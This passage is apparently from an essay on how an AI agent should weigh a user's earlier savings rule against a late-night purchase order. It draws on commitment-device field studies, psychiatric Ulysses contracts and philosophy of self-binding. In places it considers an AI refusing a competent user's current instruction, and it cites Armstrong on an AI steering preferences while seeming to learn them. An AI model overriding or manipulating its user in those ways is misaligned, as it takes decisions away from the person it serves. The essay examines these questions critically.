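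Keinan and Kivetz's samples were small, and different people rated the recent and the old choices. Someone asked for a choice from five years ago will probably remember a striking one, such as a missed wedding, rather than one of many forgotten evenings of work. Guilt may also fade because people lose track of an indulgence's bad consequences. Keinan and Kivetz exclude severe harms such as extreme debt and smoking-related disease from their finding, and in Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake* Kivetz limits it to everyday dilemmas in which the right answer isn't always clear. Trout thinks people seldom save too much.

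Changing what people think about does not necessarily help them. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz report two field experiments, at a shopping mall and around Thanksgiving, in which shoppers who anticipated their long-term regrets bought more pleasurable things and spent more. A shop could use this effect to increase sales as easily as a friend could use it to help someone.

Still, anybody designing an agent like Mara's should worry that it could take "long-term" to mean "thrifty" and side with the wrong one of a person's preferences. In 2002 Kivetz and Itamar Simonson reported that some people commit themselves in advance to indulgence. They choose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value so that they won't spend the cash on necessities. They do this when the reward is some way off, but reverse the decision when it is imminent. Their long-term preference is for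 the luxury, and they lapse when they make the sensible purchase instead.

Trout argues that important values should win over less important ones, whether they are short-term or long-term. He thinks long-term goals often win because people state them in general terms, and almost everyone would rather retire with more money than less. People do badly when they decide now which specific house they will want to retire to. On this view, an agent has better reason to trust "I want to be secure" than "I will never want anything that costs £900".

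### When neither the near nor the distant view wins

Sometimes a person's short-term and long-term preferences conflict and neither looks like a mistake. In *Humans are not agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines somebody who does not want to live beyond a hundred, but who every year wants to live until the next. Following the yearly wish means living forever, and following the long-term one means dying at a hundred while wanting to go on. It would be strange to call the wish for another year a lapse, or to dismiss a settled view about how long a good life should be.

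Asking a person which of their conflicting preferences should count can influence their answer. Armstrong imagines someone who hasn't decided and will be permanently persuaded by whichever of two philosophers they meet first, one who argues for long-term preferences or one who argues for short-term ones. The person who schedules the meeting then decides the answer while appearing only to find it out. Armstrong thinks an AI system that helps people while learning what they want will have many chances to do this.

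At 11.40, Mara's agent could ask whether she remembers why she started saving, or whether she thinks she has been too hard on herself lately. A tired person might agree with either. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes a milder case, in which a system changes a preference without any argument. A film service can make its recommendations more accurate by learning a viewer's taste, or by showing the viewer the same type of film until they come to like it.

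Villiger also discusses options that are on a par, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two careers, say medicine and philosophy, may be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin seems wrong. Chang thinks a person can then commit to one and so give themselves a reason they didn't have before. If spending and saving are on a par for Mara, her order might be such a commitment, and it wouldn't go against any earlier preference. A system that studied her past purchases would not notice this, because someone who has committed to an option behaves just like someone who preferred it all along.

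The hardest cases are choices that change what a person values. Suppose the £900 is for a one-way ticket to join a friend's farm in Portugal. Mara now prizes security, but after a year there she might not, and she can't know what that life would be like for her until she has lived it. Her present values may count against going and her future ones in favour. Villiger points out that decision theory does not specify how much weight each should have. He argues that AI cannot determine the weights either, partly because there is no fixed rate for converting other people's satisfaction with such a move into hers. The long-run criterion also fails here, because setting β to 1 corrects how heavily she weighs the future but assumes that her values will stay the same.

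### Where the standards agree

In many ordinary cases, it makes little difference which standard an agent uses. Suppose Mara has forgotten that rent is due on Friday and, even with her present bias, would care far more about paying it than about the purchase. Under the long-run criterion, she should not make the purchase. Bernheim and Rangel would discard the order as a mistake. If Mara were informed, she would cancel it at either time, and she would not want to be moved by a wish that depends on forgetting her rent. Presumably, she also has no life plan that includes losing her flat.

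The standards give different answers when Mara has the facts right and still wants to move the money. Under the long-run criterion, the agent should still keep it where it is. The standards based on agreement and on choice do not rank the two options, and it is unclear whether an ideally calm Mara would have a definite preference. The others depend on what Mara thinks of her own wish and what she was saving for, which will differ between customers. Only the long-run criterion would let the agent overrule her without knowing any of this, and it assumes the point in dispute. The agent would have to get any better grounds for resisting from Mara herself.

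## Commitment devices: how they work, who takes them up and what they achieve

Mara could give her agent those grounds by setting up a commitment device, an arrangement a person makes in advance to penalise a later lapse or make it harder. Economists have tested such devices on savers, smokers, students, office workers and gym members. The devices often change behaviour on average. But in several studies most of the people who signed up failed to keep to the plan, and some ended up worse off than if they had never been offered the device.

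### What a device restricts

A commitment device can change a later choice in three ways. A lock removes an option, as when a bank refuses withdrawals until December. A penalty leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. A notice period delays the action, for instance by having Mara's agent pay only a day after she gives the order.

Who enforces the arrangement and how hard it is to get out also matter. If Mara's agent refuses a payment that her banking app will make, she can get around the agent in a minute. Hard devices, such as locks and forfeited deposits, make getting out difficult or expensive. Labels, reminders and limits that people set for themselves and can lift at will are soft devices, which work through attention and habit.

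Some arithmetic shows why the choice of device matters. Mara's β is still 0.7 and the purchase still gives her 100 units of pleasure, but now her months vary. If she spends the £900, she later loses 130 units in a tight month but only 60 in a good one. The two kinds of month are equally likely, and she finds out which it is only on the night. Ideally she would buy only in good months.

| Device | Tight month | Good month | Average |
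|---|---|---|---|
| None | buys, −30 | buys, +40 | +5 |
| Lock | doesn't buy, 0 | can't buy, 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 13 | doesn't buy, 0 | buys and pays, +27 | +13.5 |
| Penalty of 4 | buys and pays, −34 | buys and pays, +36 | +1 |
| One day's notice | doesn't buy, 0 | buys, +40 | +20 |

The lock does worse than no device because it blocks the good purchases along with the bad ones. She feels a penalty later, like any other loss of money, so on the night she gives it only 0.7 of its full weight. A penalty of 13 then counts as 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, which stops her in a tight month because it is just more than the 9 units by which the purchase tempts her. A penalty of 4 counts as only 2.8, so she buys anyway and loses the 4 as well.

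She might still choose the penalty of 4 if she thinks her β is 0.75. She would then expect a temptation of only 2.5 units in a tight month and a penalty that weighs 3, so the penalty would seem large enough. She also prefers it to the penalty of 13 because she loses less from it in good months. A small error about herself thus leads her to pick a device that is slightly too weak, which is worse than having none.

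The notice period gives the best result because at 11.40 she is deciding about tomorrow, so β no longer gives the pleasure extra weight relative to the cost. The example somewhat overstates this advantage because it assumes that waiting a day does no harm, which would be false for a plane ticket about to sell out, and that she can't cancel the notice rule at 11.40.

### Locked accounts and compulsory instalments

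The best-known field study of a hard device took place at a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 current and former clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one but allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The bank would release the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client provided documentation. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

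Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) opened it. A year later, the average bank savings of all 710, including those who declined, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. Relative to starting balances, that was 81 percentage points more growth. Women who had shown present bias in hypothetical questions about money were more likely than other women to open the account. Among men, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

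For a small fee, 167 of the clients also took a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. Ashraf and colleagues describe this barrier as largely psychological, since the box was easy to break. The account was a much stronger barrier, but a client with an amount goal could still borrow the missing sum from a friend for five minutes and withdraw everything. They found no sign that anyone did this.

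Clients' outcomes varied widely around these averages. About half deposited nothing after the opening balance, and only six of the 62 who had set an amount goal reached it within the year. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports these figures and a second experiment on Mindanao, with another bank, that tested whether requiring people to deposit money works better than stopping them from withdrawing it.

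All 913 people in that experiment received a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. The bank then offered half of them an instalment account, which bound them to weekly or fortnightly deposits and charged a penalty for defaulting. They set the penalty themselves, and it would go to charity. The bank offered another quarter a lock like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and made no further offer to the rest, who were the control group. Of those offered each product, 27% took the instalment account and 42% took the lock. By the date people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, the instalment offer had raised average savings by 429 pesos and the lock offer by 148. People in the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos.

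The instalment account was a great success by those figures, but 55% of the people who opened one defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Among people with the lock, 79% made no deposit after the first. For the 45% of them who had made an amount goal binding, this meant the bank kept their opening deposit frozen until they reached the goal or dormancy fees used it up.

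John thinks bad luck can't explain most of the defaults, though it could explain some, since poor households lose work and fall ill. If bad luck were the main cause, people would have dropped out throughout the plan, but nearly everyone either stopped right after opening the account or completed the plan. The more likely explanation, given in the table, is that the penalty was too small to work. In an earlier draft of *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) reported that 80% of the instalment clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

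The survey data are consistent with this. John measured self-awareness by combining people's inconsistent choices about money with their own reports of how tempted they felt. Among equally inconsistent people, the more self-aware were less likely to sign up, but those who did set higher penalties and defaulted less. So the people who volunteered most readily tended to be those who had misjudged what they needed, and Mara's request for a rule doesn't prove that she has chosen a good one.

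### Smokers' deposits

A commitment device can do better than the alternative even if it fails most of its users. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had bank staff on Mindanao approach smokers in the street and invite them to put money into an account for six months, with no withdrawals. A collector visited most clients every week for further deposits. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave the rest to charity. The average client had deposited 550 pesos by the time of the test, about a fifth of a month's income.

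Of every hundred smokers offered the contract, eleven signed up and about four of those eleven passed the test. The control group had about three fewer quitters per hundred than the group offered the contract, so few of the successful clients would have quit without it. The effect was still present at twelve months. In surprise tests with no money at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts the people who missed the test.

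The other seven of the eleven lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues point out that these clients had put in less money, which limits the harm, and that several said they had cut down. John reports that clients who failed forfeited 277 pesos on average, while those who quit had saved 1,080. These figures don't show whether larger stakes helped people quit or people who were already succeeding felt safe putting in more.

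High failure rates are common. In John's review of earlier studies, only 20% of people who bet money on losing weight won the bet, and only 34% of people who prepaid for check-ups for high blood pressure went to even one. Gym members who staked money on never going fourteen days without a visit did better, with 63% succeeding.

### Deadlines, targets and pay rises

Some people restrict themselves even when the restriction brings no other benefit. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding deadlines for coursework they could have left until later. According to Giné and colleagues' summary, deadlines improved performance, but students did not always set them at the best times, which is a milder version of the savers' mistake.

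Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied data-entry workers who could take contracts that penalised them for missing a target. John singles this out as an exception to the usual low rate of follow-through, and notes that the stakes were large and were set for the workers. The workers chose their own targets cautiously. If this design explains the success, Mara would do well to choose an easy rule, such as a high spending limit, with a larger penalty than she thinks she needs.

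The most popular device in this literature requires almost no sacrifice when people sign up. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi describe a plan in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. According to Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow*, the employer approaches employees about three months before a rise is due, and the higher contribution starts with the first pay cheque after the rise, so take-home pay need not fall. At the first company to use the plan, 78% of employees offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after the fourth rise. The average saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income in 40 months.

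The plan is a soft device, since an employee can leave by completing a single form. It relies on people's reluctance to change an existing arrangement, which is also what makes automatic enrolment effective. The evidence for it is weaker than that for the locked accounts, because employees chose whether to join and those who did may have been readier to save. Still, non-joiners did not raise their saving nearly as much when their own pay went up, and a rise of ten percentage points is hard to explain by readiness to save alone.

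This is the most encouraging result for an agent, because it suggests that people can keep a rule for years while free to drop it. But an employee who leaves the pension plan gets only a slightly larger pay cheque some weeks later. Mara would be lifting her rule with the thing she wants on the screen in front of her, so inertia may not stop her for long.

### When people sign up by mistake

Economists have often taken willingness to sign such contracts as evidence that people know their own weakness. To test this, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only attraction is the pressure it creates. For a target of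 eight visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for twelve and 32% for sixteen.

They then offered the same people $80 if they went to the gym fewer than eight, twelve or sixteen times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts too. About half of those who had committed to going more also committed to going less, and people who took one kind were more likely to take the other.

Nobody with a consistent plan for self-control would want both contracts. Carrera and colleagues checked whether people had misread the second offer as a repeat of the first, or had stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the pattern. They suggest instead that people are unsure what such a contract is worth to them and make errors in valuing it. If hardly anyone would want a contract after careful thought, errors can only increase the number of people who accept one. A general tendency to accept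 anything new would have the same effect.

Another part of the experiment supports this. The researchers showed some members their own past attendance and told them, truthfully, that members of this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. These members became more realistic about themselves and less keen on the contracts to exercise more. If self-knowledge were behind the demand for contracts, demand should have risen.

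Members randomly assigned to the twelve-visit condition went 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have. But many people missed their targets and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who took the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. They used the long-run criterion, which gives a device full credit for any extra exercise. The contracts would presumably look worse under a criterion that gave more weight to people's wish to stay at home.

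The members had a self-control problem but were poor at choosing a commitment device to address it. Carrera and colleagues put their average β at 0.55, a far stronger bias than the 0.9 or so that Imai and colleagues found for effort. The members themselves believed their β was 0.84.

Carrera and colleagues note that among Kaur's data-entry workers, those who showed signs of inconsistency were more likely to choose the penalty contracts, but only after encountering them repeatedly. Their first choices seem to have been partly noise. So if an agent asks Mara, "Shall I stop you spending after ten at night?", and she says yes, it has learned less than it might seem. As in the gym experiment, it could check by asking whether she would also like a rule that makes her spend more on herself. Or it could let her try the late-night limit for a month and ask again.

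### Why demand is low, and what flexibility is worth

Outside experiments, few people buy commitment devices. Laibson observes that very few have reached the market without help from behavioural economists or their students. His example is stickK, a website where people stake money on their own goals. Karlan, who co-wrote the locked-account and smoking studies, co-founded it.

Laibson doesn't think that ignorance of one's own weakness fully explains this, and calculates how much a perfectly self-aware person would gain from commitment. The person in the example has an hour-long chore. The effort costs her between $0 and $40 depending on the day, and $20 on average, and each day of delay costs her another $5. Her β is 0.7. She can commit now to doing the chore on the first day, whatever the effort costs that day, or leave herself free to put it off.

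Committing to the deadline costs her $20 on average. Laibson's model implies that without it she will do the chore on the first day when the effort costs less than about $15, and that effort and delay will together cost her about $16. Someone with no present bias would do it on the first day when the effort costs less than $20, and would pay $15 in total. Her bias therefore costs her about $1. The deadline would cure the bias but cost her about $4 more than going without it, so she is right to refuse it.

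With other numbers, she may want the deadline, for example if the work takes nearly the same effort every day. But if setting up the contract costs her $5, counting the bother, she no longer wants it in most of those cases. This fits what people do in experiments. In Augenblick and colleagues' study of tedious work, many people chose commitment when it was free, but few did at any price above zero. In Cofone's privacy experiment, only 12 of 120 people gave up a dollar of a gift voucher to commit early to the option that kept their data private. In another group, 17 of 118 gave up a dollar to put off the choice.

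Demand for commitment devices holds up better where the temptation is severe. Frank Schilbach offered drinkers in India payments that depended on passing a breath test. According to John, 49% chose the conditional payments over unconditional ones when the choice cost them nothing, and 32% did when it cost them money.

An AI agent nearly eliminates the price that matters so much in Laibson's example, because Mara can set up a rule in a sentence. Laibson expects free devices to attract people who would never pay for one. The loss of flexibility remains, and its size depends on how the rule is written.

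Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos worked on that problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). A person's needs vary, and an ideal contract would allow spending to meet a real need but forbid spending driven only by temptation. But nobody else can observe the need, and a tempted person will claim to have one. According to John, they found that for people who value both commitment and flexibility, the best contract sets a minimum amount to save in each period.

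The rule sets a minimum because present bias pushes people only towards saving too little. Fixing the exact amount would also stop them from adjusting to good and bad months. A minimum lets them adjust as long as they stay above it, and it limits the damage where temptation would do most harm. However, it also restricts people who have a real emergency. John sees the instalment account's larger effect on savings as consistent with this theory, since that account required regular deposits and the lock required none.

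Mara could turn "Protect my savings" into a rule of this kind by telling the agent never to let her balance fall below £5,000. If she has £7,000 when she orders the £900 purchase, the agent pays at once without working out whether she has lapsed. If she has only £5,400, it doesn't pay. She could add exceptions that she can document, as the Philippine bank did with hospital bills. The agent would then have to judge her state of mind far less often, but someone must still choose the minimum balance, and the experience of John's savers suggests she may choose badly.

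### Devices made of software

People who want to limit their own computer use can already install programs that block certain websites or applications. These programs are easy to set up and abandon. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, interviewed eleven heavy computer users. Eight had tried such tools, and seven of those eight were dissatisfied. One had blocked YouTube and then needed it to study English. Because the block made no exception for studying, the user switched it off, got distracted and wasted more time than before.

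Their alternative is an assistant that reminds users of their task without blocking anything. At the start of a session, the user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more precise. Every two seconds, the model compares a screenshot with the intention and gives a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, the assistant shows a polite message asking whether the user would like to go back to the task. It repeats the message every thirty seconds until they do, and then praises them. Users can mark a message as wrong, and the model takes the correction into account for the rest of the day.

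If someone says they want to rest and watch videos, the assistant treats opening a work document as a distraction, because it doesn't assume that a good intention has to involve work.

Choi and colleagues tested the assistant for three weeks with 22 students and job seekers who had reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. Each person spent a week with the assistant, a week with a program that repeated their intention every 25 minutes, and a week with one that only recorded what they did. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. At the end of sessions, they rated how well their activity had matched their intention at 4.44 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.23 with the reminder. They rated their concentration at 3.74 with the assistant, 3.34 with the reminder and 2.90 with the recorder.

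The off-task figures call for some caution because they come from the same scoring method that triggered the messages. People may have learned to keep open the kind of screen that the model scores as on-task. Their own ratings don't have this problem, and they moved in the same direction, but by less. A good part of the improvement in concentration also occurred with the simple reminder, so writing down an intention seems to help even when nothing checks whether people follow it.

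People found the assistant more disruptive than either of the other programs, and nine of the 22 complained in interviews that it interrupted their work or added to it. Some were uneasy that it read their screens. One turned it off whenever a task involved payments, which is when Mara would most need her assistant.

The trial also tested reminders in an easier case than Mara's. Sessions lasted 46 minutes on average, so the assistant was usually reminding people of a plan they had typed within the past hour and still recognised as their own. Mara set her savings rule in the spring. By 11.40 she may well reply that she remembers it and wants the money anyway, and an assistant of this kind can then only repeat its question thirty seconds later.

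## Ulysses contracts: giving an earlier instruction authority over a later one

Mara could give her agent more power than that by telling it in the spring to refuse her on the night, whatever she says then.

The sailors in the *Odyssey* get an order of this kind. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures men to their deaths. If he wants to listen, he must stop his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, they must bind him "even more tightly", in the translation in LibreTexts' *Book XII*. In Dickinson College Commentaries' description, he does beg, straining at the ropes and signaling frantically with his eyebrows, and the crew tighten the knots until the song is out of range.

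Some commitment devices, such as an alarm clock placed across the room, work without anyone having to refuse a request. A Ulysses contract needs a helper. Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, defines it as one in which the helper agrees to make the person abide by an earlier intention when the time comes, and to ignore the person's attempt to withdraw permission for this. The second commitment is troubling because the helper must disregard an order from the person whose orders are the helper's only reason for acting.

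Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is fairly easy for the shipmates because they know in advance what will change him and when it will stop, and nobody on board thinks that dying on the Sirens' island is a reasonable choice. They also have wax in their ears, so he can't persuade them. Mara's agent has none of these advantages, and she can try to persuade it because it reads everything she types.

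### Consenting in advance to compulsory treatment

The Roman philosopher Seneca mentioned people who had once lost their self-control while sick and so ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill. In psychiatry, such orders have since taken the form of a legal document.

A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is meant for people such as those with bipolar disorder, who may spend a lot of money during manic episodes. Doctors usually can't treat people against their will until there is a risk of significant harm to their health. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), the social and financial damage often comes earlier, and patients regret it afterwards. The directive lets a patient who is well ask for compulsory treatment at that earlier point. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, notes that it differs from an ordinary advance directive in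 that the patient signs it together with a member of the treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

Without a law behind it, such an agreement may have little force. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a 1982 case in which a patient, J.S., agreed to join a trial of an experimental drug and later refused. The research unit's lawyer decided that the earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the unit withdrew him from the trial. When J.S. was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. His regret doesn't show that the lawyer was wrong, because a unit that could override refusals whenever it expected patients to be grateful later could override almost any refusal.

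The Netherlands has had a legal form for these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) sets out its requirements. The patient must specify when involuntary treatment should begin, what care it should involve, how long it may last, how long the document remains valid and whom to contact. Someone must also assess the patient's decision-making capacity when the directive is written, which Dutch law does not require for other advance directives.

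The patient sets the trigger, but a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment, so neither the patient nor the treating doctor decides alone whether the trigger has been met. To revoke or amend the directive, the patient must meet the same conditions as for making it, including the capacity assessment. A patient in a manic episode will probably fail that assessment, but one who has calmly changed their mind can pass it and withdraw.

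Dutch law also protects competent refusal in compulsory care generally. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) explains that clinicians have to respect a competent patient's objection unless the patient's life is in danger or there is a serious risk to others. A district court, Rechtbank Gelderland (2022), applied the same principle where the disorder endangered only the patient. The rule is not about self-binding directives, but it suggests that a directive would be hard to enforce against a patient who can still decide, as Mara can at 11.40.

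### When the plan meets the crisis

For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with directives and one policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. We would expect this because the researchers looked for people who had chosen to use directives, so the interviewees' accounts of what went wrong are more informative.

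The trigger was often hard to apply. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient admitted it is difficult to tell when that becomes the start of mania. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say that things were not going well. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A nurse practitioner also described a case in which everyone, including the court, thought treatment should start at once, but the authorisation still did not arrive within the three days it was supposed to take.

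Some directives worked without anyone enforcing them. The policy expert said that just having one gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. Mara might likewise drop the purchase when she sees her own words from the spring, and then the agent wouldn't have to refuse her.

The Dutch delays come from the second psychiatrist and the judge, who are there to catch mistakes. An AI agent would avoid these delays, since it can check a rule and act on it within a second, but nobody reviews its decision at 11.40.

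### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest body of evidence on whether people want to be bound in this way comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das et al., 2021). The paper uses an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. The survey asked whether people should have their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was a good idea.

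The researchers then analysed the reasons written down by 565 respondents, of whom 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 (12%) were against and 37 (7%) were ambivalent. In this group, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34% had been detained there.

Of the 463 supporters, 411 said their reason was that illness distorts their thinking. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time (58) or greater control over their own lives (36). So supporters defended the directive mainly by saying which of their judgements was really theirs, and much less often by saying it would lead to better results.

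About half of the 65 opponents raised practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Twenty-six argued that what they think when ill is still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive and happy, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive covering mania as well as depression.

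These percentages probably overstate support for the idea. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The 82% is also less representative than the 77%, because ambivalent people were much less likely to explain their answer. Still, most respondents were willing to be held to a plan against their later objections. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

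That willingness doesn't extend to a case like Mara's. At 11.40 she is tired and badly wants something, but she understands how much £900 is and what will happen if she spends it. Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents, whichever side they took, assumed that a directive would apply only once the person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Gergel and colleagues read this as evidence against "competence-insensitive" directives, which would bind people regardless of capacity. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the arguments for and against self-binding directives. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, the researchers want pilot projects for "capacity-sensitive" directives, with safeguards that include independent review.

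### Binding someone who is still competent

People routinely bind themselves by signing contracts. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) points out that regret rarely releases someone from a contract, although courts have second-guessed some agreements on matters of great personal significance. But an ordinary contract protects another party, who may have relied on it. If the agent releases Mara from her spring instruction, only she loses, so the instruction's authority must have a different basis.

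The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic analysis of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On Elster's account, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make themselves more likely to carry out another later, and they do it by changing something outside their own heads, as Ulysses did with ropes, rather than by making a firm resolution. This explains why a rational person who expects to be irrational might want to be tied up, but not whether the crew may go on holding him after he tells them to stop.

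Elster had compared self-binding to the writing of constitutions, but he took much of that back in a book of 2000, also called *Ulysses Unbound*. People who write constitutions mostly bind others, and they tend to write them in turbulent times, when they may be no calmer than the people they are binding. If Mara made her savings rule in a panic after opening a pension statement, she too may have been no calmer than the later self it binds. She is also binding someone else if her earlier and later selves are as separate as two generations of citizens.

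The philosopher Derek Parfit explored that possibility in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that this request does not release her from her promise, as if she had obligations to two different people.

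The middle-aged nobleman is competent, so his case seems to support a charter for Mara. But it depends on a deep and lasting change in him, whereas Mara at 11.40 is still the same person and will be back to normal by breakfast. Keeping the wife's promise would also benefit the peasants, while keeping the agent's would benefit only Mara. And if the older nobleman really is somebody else, the young one had no obvious right to give away the older man's land, because he would be exercising power over another person rather than over his own life.

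Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who defined paternalism) and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a harder case. People in the later stages of dementia may lose their sense of what used to matter to them, and Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether others should still consider their former values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her simple routines. Suppose that years earlier she had signed an instruction to refuse treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now gets pneumonia.

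Dworkin thought we should follow the earlier instruction. He argued that people have an interest in enjoying themselves, but also have "critical interests" in their lives going well by their own standards. Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so he thought her earlier view should stand. Dresser replied that many people take things as they come and have no plan for their lives as a whole. She added that few people who sign these documents know much about what living with dementia would be like for them. She also argued that the woman who would die of pneumonia if the instruction were followed now enjoys her life, and that her present interests deserve protection even if she once expected to despise them.

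Dworkin and Dresser would both let Mara's decision at 11.40 override the one she made in spring, if she is competent at 11.40. Dworkin considered a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document saying he must not be given a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one out of weakness, and who then pleads for one when his life depends on it. Dworkin thought that if the man is competent when he pleads, his plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy and replaces the earlier decision. He gave the earlier self authority only when the later self could no longer exercise autonomy. Neither Dworkin nor Dresser, then, would let an agent permanently refuse a competent Mara.

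Others are more willing to bind a competent person. Standing and Lawlor argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes the usual test when refusing treatment may still be less competent than when signing the contract. That description fits a tired Mara reasonably well, but it also fits most adults at the end of a long day, and Standing and Lawlor were writing about people with severe episodic illnesses who had relapsed before.

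Franklin-Hall's test in *Binding the Self* is the most useful for an agent. A person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only so far as her earlier will is a better expression than her later will of the values she still holds. Ulysses at the mast still wants to get home, so his crew may hold him. If the nobleman has truly lost his ideals, his wife may let him have the land. Mara's rule has authority at 11.40 if she still cares about her savings as much as ever and is being carried away, but not if she has come to think she was too frugal. The agent can't see whether she has changed her mind. A short delay does her little harm if she has, and gives her time to recover if she hasn't, so it is much easier to justify than a refusal.

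### Schrage's charter

By default, an agent follows what its user wants at the time of the prompt, even when that conflicts with what the user wants at other times. Schrage's remedy is the charter, which sets out what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask first.

The paper includes a sample for a chief financial officer. The agent may carry out routine actions that established policy covers, but it may not automatically put the officer's latest instruction above thresholds or commitments the officer set earlier. When an order conflicts with one of these, the agent must raise the conflict before doing anything to resolve it. It shows the officer the earlier commitment, the proposed action, the relevant evidence and the downsides of going ahead or reconsidering.

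Suppose the officer orders the vendor renewal at 11pm despite the 5% rule. The sample charter requires more than a click on "confirm" for a material decision. The agent asks what has changed, and the officer has to point to an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. For example, the only rival supplier may have gone bankrupt last week, which changes an assumption and is a good reason to pay more. If the officer just wants to clear the queue and go to bed, nothing on the list has changed, and the agent makes that clear.

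Schrage does not say whether the agent then signs the renewal. It probably has to, because the sample charter explicitly allows the officer to reconsider and reverse past decisions. Schrage compares the officer to Ulysses lashed to a digital mast, but the charter is closer to a demand for reasons than to a Ulysses contract, since the officer can undo an earlier decision by explaining why.

Tired people can invent reasons for overriding an earlier instruction. Schrage expects that whichever self is in control will interpret matters in its own favour, and suggests a second agent to argue against it. That might help the officer of a large company, but few people shopping late at night would put up with a debate between two programs about their purchases.

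Schrage denies that any self is superior to the others and bases a charter's authority on how the person wrote it: after reflection, as an explicit commitment, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by how things turn out. Requiring distance from temptation favours the calm self again, and anyone who thinks that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them will reject that condition. The last condition is fairer because the calm self can fail it. Schrage's agent records each departure from the charter and its eventual outcome, and these records could show that the officer's late-night exceptions were mostly wise.

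Schrage also worries that an agent that obeys a charter too well will hold people to their earlier preferences and prevent them from becoming anyone they had not already planned to be. His sample charter is therefore meant to separate deliberate revision from drift, and does not require consistency. Schrage suggests things to measure, such as the gap between the recorded plan and what happened, but gives no results from anyone who has worked under a charter.

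### A charter for Mara

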